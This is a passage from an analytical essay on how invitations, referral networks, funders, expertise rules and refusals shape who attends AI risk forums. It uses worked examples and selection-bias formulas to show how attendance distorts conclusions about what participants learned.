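Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of their safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged to be mainly about either subject. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, then combined each author's paper scores into an author score. Among the 4,564 authors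 with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author ties were within one field. Random pairing would give about half, because the two fields are similar in size.

The difference is large, but the method probably exaggerates it. An author's field depends on keywords in the same papers that link her to her co-authors, so people who write together tend to get the same label automatically. Also, 51% of these authors had keywords from both lists, and the study's percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with each author being assigned to a single field. Many ties "within one field" may therefore connect people who have worked on both.

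Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and checked how many ran through the best-connected people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their results table counts authors instead and shows the top 5% on 88.1% of the chains. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between the fields.

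The evidence on distance is also mixed. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, research labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which gives four modes:

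| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement: leaving the other side's arguments alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: working alongside each other without discussing differences | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: facing disagreements while looking for shared work | High | High | 59 |

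Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% were disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers were openly hostile, although people may be more hostile on a panel than in print.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measured it as a pair of low scores. An engineer who writes about making an image classifier cope with noise will get low scores without having refused anything. They also do not compare the result with other neighbouring fields, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

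The scores are somewhat unreliable. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their first judgments agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when they found those reasons persuasive. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but this second check was not independent of the model.

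Neither study included data on invitations, and a researcher can recommend people she has never written with or cited. Nor did either study cover accelerationists or industry sceptics as camps, so we can't tell from the results how far an organiser's contacts extend to them. Still, I think the studies make it likely that an organiser who starts by asking her co-authors will hear mostly about people in her own field. How much that matters depends on later rounds of referral.

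#### A worked example of referral

Suppose that a field has two camps, A and B. When members of A recommend someone for a forum, they choose a fellow member 90% of the time. Members of B choose their own camp 80% of the time, and so recommend someone from A the other 20%. (These numbers are invented.) If a share *p* of the people in one round belongs to A, the share in the next round is:

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

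If an organiser starts only with people from A, *p* = 1. People from A then make up 90% of the first round of recommendations, 83% of the second and 78% of the third. Their share settles at two thirds, because putting two thirds into the formula gives two thirds back. The gap between their share and two thirds shrinks by 30% each round, so about half of the organiser's starting bias remains after two rounds.

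Now suppose the organiser starts only with people from B. The first round is 20% A and the second is 34%. The field and its habits are the same, and both organisers might honestly report having asked widely, but after two rounds one has a group that is 83% A and the other has a group that is 34% A.

The example assumes that everyone makes the same number of recommendations and that everyone recommended accepts. It also counts only the newest round. A real forum would probably include the earlier rounds too, which would make the bias worse. If the forum starts with 10 members from A and each person recommends two new people, two rounds produce a forum of 70, of whom about 61 (87%) belong to A. Even the long-run figure of two thirds may not match A's share of the field, because it depends on whom people recommend, not on how many people each camp has.

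When homophily is weaker, the effect of the first invitations fades faster. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own field. If people recommended guests in those proportions and an organiser started only with safety researchers, 62% of guests would be from safety after two rounds, and the share would settle at 55% in the long run. It is unknown whether people choose guests the way they choose co-authors.

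To see how referral affects who attends, a researcher would need to know who suggested each guest and which camp each of the two belonged to. Most forums don't publish this, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports some of it for a workshop on open AI. A steering committee helped shape a list of 88 people, and a nomination form meant to reduce reliance on established networks added 12. Seventy-five people registered, so at least 63 of them came from the original list.

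### Funders' networks

A funder can suggest guests or object to them. It can also affect the guest list indirectly, if the organisers look for participants among the other projects it supports. Funding can also affect who attends. A grant from the US National Science Foundation helped about a third of the participants travel to the workshop on open AI.

Direct evidence that funders have narrowed AI risk forums is scarce. The clearest warning in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, is about the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. This suggests that funding can damage a forum's reputation,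 which may affect who accepts an invitation, but it is not evidence about whom the organisers invited.

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to use foundations that have no strong ties to a political party and are not particularly hawkish or dovish towards the participating countries. A foundation could meet both criteria and still be firmly committed to one view of AI risk.

Shared funding by itself is weak evidence that a funder influenced the guest list. A foundation worried about catastrophe will fund both a forum on the subject and the people who study it, so many guests may have its grants even if nobody at the foundation saw the list. Correspondence in which the funder proposed or vetoed names would be better evidence. Without that, one could check whether its grantees were more likely to be invited than similarly qualified people on the same longlist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left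 the influence of funding on the divide between safety and ethics as an open question.

### Nomination by governments

Organisers can let someone else choose the participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel chosen by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. This kind of nomination interrupts the chain of referrals, since a ministry in Nairobi or Santiago need not know any of the chair's friends. But officials may well pick people who already advise them, and so pass over their government's critics.

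Guest and colleagues point out that the organisers of an intergovernmental meeting generally choose which governments to invite, and each government chooses whom to send. The organisers' choice can carry over to later meetings. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the 27 countries and the European Union that Britain invited to the ministerial day at Bletchley all took part again in Seoul the next year.

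Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to choose participants, all of which mainly set rules about countries rather than views of AI risk. The host can decide, which is quick but may look like favouritism. Countries can qualify under fixed criteria, which gives continuity but may let a few powerful states dominate. A permanent core can meet with guests chosen by the host, which risks tension between the two groups. Every country can attend, which makes the summit more legitimate but agreement harder.

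The organisers' letters requesting nominations would be useful evidence, as would the names of any nominees they turned down. If organisers ask for "an expert on catastrophic risk", they narrow the panel before any government replies. If the request was neutral and the nominees still held similar views, a researcher could compare their earlier statements with those of other experts in the same countries to see whether the governments' choices narrowed the panel.

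### Standards of expertise

A forum's rule for who counts as an expert can determine the mix of guests before organisers consider any names. Schroeder and colleagues found that women were 22% of professors of evolutionary biology at ten leading universities, but 39% of lecturers. Women were also 29% of first authors and 16% of last authors on evolutionary papers in two top journals. Their 23% share of the original invitations to speak therefore looks fair if speakers should be professors, but low if they should be lecturers.

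In AI, invitation rules often concern technical training. Guest and colleagues recommend that dialogues between people from American and Chinese institutions, among others, mainly include participants with a background in machine learning or AI. They argue, reasonably, that technical questions more often have clear right answers, so rivals can work on them together. The rule would admit an industry sceptic who builds models but turn away many ethics scholars who trained in law, philosophy or sociology.

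A different rule, requiring invitees to have several papers at specialist, peer-reviewed conferences, could favour the ethics field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two established conferences, but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. They had to collect some of the safety work from websites, where safety researchers often publish first. The rule would therefore probably exclude some prominent safety researchers.

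Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. The first, on governing the most advanced AI, would include the leading AI companies and countries selected by criteria such as AI capability, expert talent and regulation. The second, on AI in the public interest, would include a wider range of voices. They argue that a small group can reach agreements that a large one can't, but acknowledge that selective criteria can look biased. I worry that people who dispute the focus on advanced AI would mostly end up in the second track, while decisions about governing advanced AI were made in the first.

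This mechanism is the easiest for outsiders to test, provided the organisers publish their criteria. A researcher can apply the criteria to a broad list of people in the field and count how many from each camp qualify. The criteria explain the absence of ethics scholars if hardly any qualify, but not if dozens do and none were invited. An exception made for only one camp, such as inviting a philosopher who fears extinction to a meeting officially for engineers, would also suggest that the criteria don't fully explain who was invited.

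### An agenda that presupposes the disputed belief

Believers and doubters can both discuss how likely humans are to lose control of AI. But if the question is how governments should prevent it, doubters can do little except object to the question. Fischer and Leifeld observe that founding a forum gives its founder a chance to frame the problem to suit the founder's political goals and show the public that the issue deserves attention.

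Some organisers of AI risk forums announce their starting point. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety works on "extreme AI risk". AI Safety Connect described its 10-person workshop as building on a call for "red lines", or firm limits on AI, that more than 200 leaders had signed.

Guest and colleagues go further and suggest whom to invite. Participants should want to solve the issues under discussion, see the problem realistically and appreciate how hard it might be to solve. They should also be honest, well connected and willing to follow the forum's norms. The issue here is catastrophic risk from AI systems with the wrong goals. Someone who considers that risk imaginary could be honest, courteous and very well connected and still not meet the criterion of wanting to solve it.

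The criteria come largely from handbooks on "track II" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between members of hostile groups. They make sense there because both sides know that a conflict exists, so asking for people who want to solve the problem screens out troublemakers. When people dispute whether the problem exists, the same criterion also screens out those who doubt that it does.

Guest and colleagues ask for diverse opinions about the other countries taking part, so that both hawks and doves attend, but not about whether AI is dangerous. They also worry that talk of very powerful AI can make participants keener to build it, which gives an organiser a reason to be especially wary of accelerationists. They defend the narrow scope by arguing that a meeting about every possible harm would treat each one superficially, and they welcome separate dialogues on other risks.

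Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, also worked on the first of the International Dialogues, held in the month the guide came out, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. A shared author doesn't prove that the dialogues chose their guests by the guide's criteria. The invitation letters and selection notes would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that the organisers had fixed the agenda first and then passed over qualified people for rejecting its premise.

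## Why do people decline, leave or attend in protest?

A forum can end up one-sided even if the organiser invites every camp in equal numbers, because invitees who reject the forum's premise may decline to attend, walk out or refuse to sign. This self-selection can narrow a forum as much as the organiser's choices do, and it is harder for outsiders to observe because most people refuse in private.

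### Five kinds of absence

A person can be missing from a forum, or from its final statement, for five different reasons.

| Kind of absence | Who decided | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Never invited | The organisers | The invitation list |
| Invited and declined | The invitee | The invitation list and the reply |
| Unable to come | Often nobody | The reply, or the person's own account |
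| Left early | Usually the participant | Session records or witnesses |
| Attended but would not sign | The participant | The attendance list compared with the signatures |

An attendance list doesn't show whether absent people weren't invited, chose not to come or had a clash of dates. The apparent absence of ethics scholars at Dumfries House, for example, could have any of these explanations.

Traffic kept some people from events at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, so not every absence there was a refusal. Yoshua Bengio addressed a gathering at the Canadian Embassy by video after a roadblock held him up for 45 minutes, according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sara Hooker, who runs Adaption Labs, missed a dinner with the prime minister after four hours in traffic. TIME reported that some delegates could not attend their own panels. Indian civil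 society groups were also scarce, but probably for other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* linked their low turnout to the shrinking freedom of human rights groups in India, and Brookings noted complaints that civil society had been physically excluded.

Declining is hard to distinguish from being unable to come. Busy people make time for what they think matters, and someone who objects to a forum may avoid an argument by saying they are too busy.

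Early departures are ambiguous too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance gave his speech and left before the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a symbol of how far apart America and Europe were on AI policy. That may be right, but he could also have left because of a tight schedule.

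### Reasons to refuse, and when they are good ones

Attending a forum can seem to endorse a framing the attendee rejects. The Paris declaration opens by noting that participants from over 100 countries had gathered, including civil society groups, companies and academics (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Only 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, according to CSIS. A critic who went to Paris to object to the whole approach would still be counted among the participants.

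In an essay about the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute (2026) argued more broadly that AI summits make voluntary commitments look legitimate, which can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also complained that these commitments mostly cover future risks from the most advanced systems and neglect labour, competition and children's safety online. Groups that campaign against the power of technology companies therefore had to decide how to respond to the summit.

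Industry sceptics can also object to a forum's framing. *Existential Risk?*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that AI carries risks such as bias, job losses and concentrated power, but its author struggles to see how AI could cause human extinction. Someone with that view has little to offer a meeting on preventing extinction, and may not want to be listed among its experts.

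This is a good reason to refuse to attend if the organisers have decided the conclusion in advance or plan to publish a single statement in everyone's name. It is a weaker reason if participants can publish their own dissent, as the AI Now Institute and others did at Bletchley.

Critics may also suspect that the organisers invite them only for appearances. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe events at which safety and ethics researchers talk past each other, as each side states its priorities and avoids the hard questions. Such events can help hold a broad coalition together, but they also let people cite the other side's concerns to deflect criticism without changing what they do.

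In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, the AI ethics scholar Abeba Birhane (2025) describes giving a keynote at the 2025 AI for Good Summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises. She had sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to either remove material they objected to or hold a fireside chat without slides. She cut mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes", because she thought it better to deliver some of her message than none. But she refused to cut a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes". The organisers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later and let her speak.

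Birhane counted 82 speakers on the summit's main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Her account gives one side of a dispute, and the summit was about AI's benefits rather than its catastrophic risks. Still, she was invited and given a prominent slot but did not fully control what she could say, and a researcher working from the speaker list would have counted her as evidence of balance.

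An invitee has good reason to fear that she has been invited only for appearances if the organisers will not let critics choose their own topics or comment on the draft statement. She can ask about this before accepting, though Birhane sent an abstract early and the organisers still removed material from her slides. But because Birhane chose to speak rather than refuse, she could publish both versions of the slides and show exactly what the organisers had removed.

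Attending a forum unpaid takes a larger share of staff time at a small organisation than at a large one. If a forum takes one employee a week, including preparation and travel, that is 2% of the week's work for a 50-person policy team, but a quarter of it for a charity with four staff. The Paris summit came with around 100 side events over about ten days, and few charities could have covered many of them. A shortage of time is nearly always a good reason to decline, and it implies no objection to the forum. Taking part through a written submission requires less time. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026.

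People who are content with current policy have less to gain from talks about changing it. *Existential Risk?* cites the computer scientist Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of the AI community is busy building useful software and does not share fears about existential risk. If he is right, most of them have little reason to attend a forum while policy is unlikely to change. Staying away becomes riskier once new rules look likely, because the people who attend may help to write them.

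Distrust of opponents is a weaker reason, since people who stay away have less chance to find out that they are wrong about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that researchers who avoid the dispute between safety and ethics can concentrate on technical work and protect their funding from political fights. But avoidance preserves caricatures, such as the idea that ethics researchers all deny AI's capabilities, or that safety researchers are all strongly committed to putting the far future first. Distrust is more reasonable when it is based on something the organisers did, such as cutting a previous speaker's slides, than when it is based on the camp they belong to.

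Others stay away because they have better routes to influence. A campaigner might achieve more by spending the day with a parliamentary committee that is drafting a law. Governments have the most alternatives, since a powerful one can start its own forum. In June 2026, the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of economic growth through AI. A small charity can't start its own forum, and the route it prefers may not influence the same decision. A good relationship with one parliament may be little help if governments are settling the matter between themselves.

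The argument that staying away leaves the conclusions to others is strong if participants write those conclusions, because an objector who attends may get a sentence changed. It is much weaker if someone has already drafted them. In Paris, the organisers' intended statement had leaked and was "the talk of the town" by the first morning, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Governments could still refuse to sign it, but an academic who arrived that day probably had little chance of changing it.

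### A small model of attendance

A simple sum shows how these reasons combine. Suppose that a person values the influence she would gain by attending at 4 and the prestige at 3, while the time costs her 2. She also pays a cost, *e*, for seeming to endorse the event. Her gain from attending is:

4 + 3 − 2 − *e* = 5 − *e*

The units are arbitrary, and staying at home counts as zero. Someone who broadly accepts the forum's premise might have an endorsement cost of 1, so she would gain 4 by attending and accepts. A critic with an endorsement cost of 8 would lose 3 by attending, so he declines, even though the organisers sent him the same invitation. Prestige alone would change his decision only if it exceeded 6, twice its current value.

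Other reasons for refusing correspond to changes in other numbers. If attending takes time worth 7 to a four-person charity, the charity is worse off by 1 overall, even if it loses only 1 from endorsement. Someone content with current policy might value influence at 0, so time worth 2 and a loss of 1 from endorsement would exactly cancel out the prestige. If the sympathetic invitee could gain 5 by spending the same days on something else, she would do that instead.

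The model also helps to explain the word "force" in the forum hypothesis. So far, the critic has lost nothing by staying away. Suppose instead that he loses 4, because officials will stop consulting people who were not there. Attending means a loss of only 3, so he attends. He would still prefer that the forum had never happened, so "force" is a fair description, even though nobody has compelled him.

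Greater prestige could also put critics off. The public gives more weight to a famous forum's guest list, so appearing on it may look like a stronger endorsement. If each extra point of prestige adds half a point to what the critic loses by appearing to endorse the forum, he attends only if prestige exceeds 9. If each extra point adds a full point, no amount of prestige is enough. The organisers would do better to reduce that loss. At the original level of prestige, the critic attends once it falls below 5, which might happen if they promised to publish his dissent alongside the main statement.

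Company leaders seem willing to attend prestigious events. Tanner and colleagues report that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies joined the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies for a working lunch in June 2026. The next month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on a new AI for Good commission that pairs executives with heads of state. But these examples don't show that prestige can draw executives to events they are very reluctant to endorse, because they may have had no objection to the lunch or the commission.

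The model leaves out refusals on principle. Someone who thinks the organisers are complicit in a serious wrong may refuse to attend, whatever prestige or other benefits attending would realistically bring.

### What people in each camp have done

Public complaints about forums are much easier to find than first-hand accounts of declining an invitation. People who decline privately leave no public record, so the known cases probably overrepresent those who wanted others to hear their objections.

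Birhane is the clearest case of an ethics scholar attending in protest. She nearly withdrew but did speak. The civil society groups that criticised the Bletchley summit from inside had also accepted their invitations, and many of the outside groups that signed the letter had never been invited. None of these cases involves an ethics scholar declining an invitation.

Safety advocates in Paris objected to the declaration rather than to attending. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, calling the text extremely vague and lacking in ambition, according to CSIS. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* quotes its co-founder Max Tegmark, who called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". Bengio still appeared at many of the side events, some of which dealt with the loss of human control over AI. CSIS wrote that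 safety advocates seemed to hold an entirely separate summit from the investors and companies.

Company representatives can take part while disclosing or promising little. Stan reported that the executives at Dumfries House did not publicly commit to any changes. In Paris, many companies had met the safety commitments they made at the previous summit in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework at the event, and they used the stage to promote new products instead. A company may have good legal or commercial reasons not to make promises in public. Still, these examples suggest that attendance is poor evidence of what a company was willing to discuss.

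There is least evidence about industry sceptics and accelerationists. *Existential Risk?* helps to explain why a sceptic might turn down an invitation, but someone who rejects an argument may still be willing to discuss it. For accelerationists, the nearest evidence is Vance's speech in Paris, which favoured faster AI development over regulation, but he did attend, and he spoke for a government. This is too little to show whether accelerationists usually refuse such invitations or seldom receive them.

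### Governments that would not sign

Governments leave a fuller record of their reasons because journalists and legislators ask for them. The United States and Britain took part in the Paris summit but declined to sign its declaration. The co-hosts, France and India, did secure China's signature (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

The American government reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impacts and the United Nations. If that report is correct, the Americans got only part of what they wanted, because the declaration promotes the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and calls for AI to be sustainable. AI safety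 had largely disappeared from the summit's official documents, but the Americans may not be responsible for that, since the French government had already moved the summit's focus towards adoption and investment.

Britain gave a different explanation. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address national security. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Another minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard" to agree a text it could support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

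Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. But John Tasioulas, a professor at Oxford, wrote in the university's *Expert Comment* that Britain's refusal to sign seemed to reflect both alignment with the United States and an existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the European Union's.

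Britain's signature on the sustainability agreement counts a little against Tasioulas's view, since environmental language was one of the things the Americans reportedly disliked. The government gave much the same explanation in February and July, but this is weak evidence that the explanation was complete, because ministers usually repeat an official reason once they have given it. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought that refusing was a mistake whatever the motive (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025).

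A missing signature on the Paris declaration could therefore mean that a government wanted less international oversight of AI or more attention to security. If any country had followed the Future of Life Institute's advice not to sign, a missing signature could also have meant that its government wanted stronger safety commitments. Counting every country that refused to sign as sceptical about AI risk would group together governments with nearly opposite views.

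In February 2026, the United Nations General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia, whom the Ukrainian representative accused of close links to Russian state institutions.

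The United States then took part in the Global Dialogue it had objected to, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, in July. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level", meaning by officials rather than political leaders. A government can evidently reject a forum's authority and still want to argue its case there.

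It is harder to tell why the United States declined to sign the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second in its series. Bengio, who chaired the report, confirmed that the country declined after commenting on earlier versions. The US Department of Commerce, which the first report had named among its backers, did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. The government may have disagreed with the findings or simply been withdrawing from international agreements, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

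## How does selection distort conclusions about learning?

Invitations and refusals determine whose beliefs a forum can change and whose beliefs a researcher can measure before and after it. Selection bias is the error of assuming that participants' results hold for people who differ from them in relevant ways. Studies of learning are especially prone to it, because open-minded people may be more likely both to attend a forum and to learn something there.

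### Agreement, belief change and the gap between camps

An invented forum is useful here because the example can include the beliefs of everyone who did not attend, which real forums rarely record.

Suppose a field has 50 believers and 50 doubters, who each rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Every believer answers 80, and the doubters average 20. Eighteen believers attend a forum, along with two unusually moderate doubters, who both answer 50. The forum's average is therefore 77 before anyone learns anything, compared with 50 in the whole field.

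During the forum, the two moderates move from 50 to 60 and nobody else moves. In this example, people at 55 or above will sign a joint statement that AI could cause a catastrophe.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the room willing to sign | 90% | 100% |
| Average rating in the room | 77 | 78 |
| Gap between the camps in the room | 30 | 20 |
| Gap between the whole camps | 60 | 59.6 |

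All 20 signatories agreed at the end, but 18 of them arrived ready to sign. The two doubters each moved ten points, so the average belief among signatories changed by only one point during the forum. This closed the gap in the room by a third but the gap between the whole camps by less than 1%, because the doubters' change raised the average of their 50-person camp by only 0.4 points.

Comparing the whole field before the forum with the attendees after it makes the forum look much more persuasive than it was. The field's average was 50 and the attendees' final average was 78, but 27 of the 28 points between them come from who attended. Similarly, the gap was 60 between the whole camps and 20 between the attendees at the end, but three quarters of that difference was there before the forum opened, because only moderate doubters came.

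A researcher can also get a misleading result by sorting people into camps according to what they believe afterwards. The moderates now lean towards believing in catastrophe, so she might move them into the believers' camp. That camp would then have 52 members with an average of 79.2, and the doubters would have 48 with an average of 18.75. The gap would widen from 60 to about 60.5, even though the only people who changed their minds moved towards the other side. She can avoid this by fixing each person's camp at the invitation date, as in the rule for sorting participants.

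The forum can still succeed if its direct effect on the camps is small. If each moderate went home and persuaded five other doubters to move 10 points, the doubters' average would rise by another 2 points, five times the direct effect. Someone would have to survey the camp again later to detect this, because a questionnaire on the last afternoon would be too early.

### The selection formula

The example so far covers what happened to the people who came. It is harder to know whether other doubters would have learned as much if they had come too. The error from assuming that they would is the mean change among attendees minus the mean change everyone would show if they attended. This error exactly equals the covariance between attendance and the change each person would show if they attended, divided by the attendance rate.

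In symbols, let *D* be how far a person's rating would move if she attended. Let *R* be 1 if she does attend and 0 if she stays away, and let *f* be the share of people who attend. If *m*₁ is the average of *D* among attendees and *m* is its average among everyone, then:

*m*₁ − *m* = Cov(*R*, *D*) / *f*

The covariance is positive if people who would move further upwards are more likely to attend, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if attendance is unrelated to how far people would move.

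*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the formula for samples of any kind and traces the idea to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross. The proof starts from the covariance, which is the average of *R* × *D* minus *f* × *m*. Because *R* is 0 for absent people, the average of *R* × *D* is *f* × *m*₁. Dividing the covariance by *f* then leaves *m*₁ − *m*. The result needs no assumptions about why people came, since it only rewrites the difference between two averages.

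The same calculation can be applied to the 50 doubters. Two attend, so *f* is 0.04, and each moves 10 points. If none of the other 48 would have moved, the average change under full attendance would be 20/50, or 0.4 points. The covariance is 0.4 − (0.04 × 0.4) = 0.384, and dividing by 0.04 gives 9.6. The attendees' average of 10 points therefore overstates what the camp would have learned by 9.6 points.

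Suppose instead that the other 48 would each have moved 15 points, perhaps because they had never heard the arguments and the moderates had. The average for the whole camp would then be 14.8, the covariance would be −0.192, and the attendees' average would be 4.8 points too low. The attendance list and completed questionnaires would be the same in both cases, so the organisers could not tell from their records which is true.

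What a person learns at a forum depends on who else attends. A forum with all 50 doubters would be very different from one with two, so "if everyone attended" has to mean that each absent person separately joins the forum as it was. The formula therefore measures the error in generalising from these attendees to other people, but doesn't predict how a balanced forum would have gone.

#### Why a bigger forum may not help

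Meng also splits the error into three parts:

*m*₁ − *m* = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between attending and how far people would move, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those movements. The middle factor depends only on the attendance rate. If *ρ* is 0.2 and *σ* is 10 points, the error is 9.8 points when 4% of a camp attends, 2 points when half attends, and 1 point when 80% attends.

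The number of people who attend matters less than one might expect. In a survey before the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a simple random sample of about 400. He calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied the same method to a poll before the 2024 election and found that selection reduced the effective sample size by more than 99% in the biggest states.

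For signatures on a statement about AI, the correlation between agreeing and being counted is much stronger, because people sign if they agree. Adding thousands of names makes the list more impressive but not a better guide to what the field believes.

The formula also requires accurate ratings. If a polite guest writes down 60 when she still believes 50, her answer adds a separate error, and Meng warns that such errors are much harder to deal with.

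### Why the bias can run either way

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, gives two sources of selection bias. People may select themselves. For example, a study of wages includes women who took a job because it paid more than their time at home was worth to them, but leaves out women who chose to stay home. The analyst may also do the selecting, for instance by keeping only stable families in a study of married women's work. Heckman argues that both distort results in the same way. Organiser selection and self-selection can therefore cause the same error in a forum, and a researcher who has explained only one can't assume the bias is gone.

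Selection may exaggerate how much people learn, because curious people are more likely both to accept an invitation from the other side and to change their minds once they attend. The two moderates may be such people, in which case the absent doubters would have learned less than they did.

But committed representatives also attend forums. A lobbyist paid to defend a trade association's position might attend because she values the influence and doesn't mind the time. Suppose both of the doubters' places go to lobbyists who will never move, and half of the other 48 doubters would have moved 10 points if they had attended. The observed change among doubters is zero, while the average for the whole camp would have been 4.8 points. Because of who attended, an observer could wrongly conclude that doubters cannot learn from believers.

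#### Two kinds of absentee

Both biases can operate at once. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) could study this unusually well because it checked a survey against official records that also covered the people who hadn't answered. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to answer questions about work during the first Covid lockdown. It randomly gave some of them a better chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, and it sent reminders to people who hadn't responded.

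The incentives and the reminders brought in different people. Those who answered only because of the higher incentives had earned an average of about $6,800 a month before the lockdown, compared with about $3,700 for those who would have answered without an incentive, though the $6,800 figure is imprecise. People who answered after a late reminder had lower earnings than those who answered earlier. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people saw the invitation and thought it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it.

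An AI forum probably has both kinds of absentees too. A prominent sceptic who reads the invitation and refuses may be very hard to persuade, while an engineer who never opens the email may have no firm view. Grouping them together would hide this difference, and a forum that attracted one kind with prestige or travel money might end up with less typical participants than before.

That is roughly what happened in Norway. The higher incentives raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%, but the survey overstated average earnings before the lockdown by 30%, compared with 18% without incentives. In terms of Meng's formula, more people took part, but the correlation between taking part and earnings grew. Weighting the answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. So an AI forum that matched the field perfectly by profession and country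 could still have participants who were unusually open to persuasion.

#### Ceiling effects

People who already agree can't move much further toward agreement. In the invented forum, a believer at 80 can rise by at most 20 points, while the average doubter who did not attend could rise by more than 81. If every attendee finished at 100, the attendees' average would rise by 23 points, whereas the average of the whole field could rise by 50.

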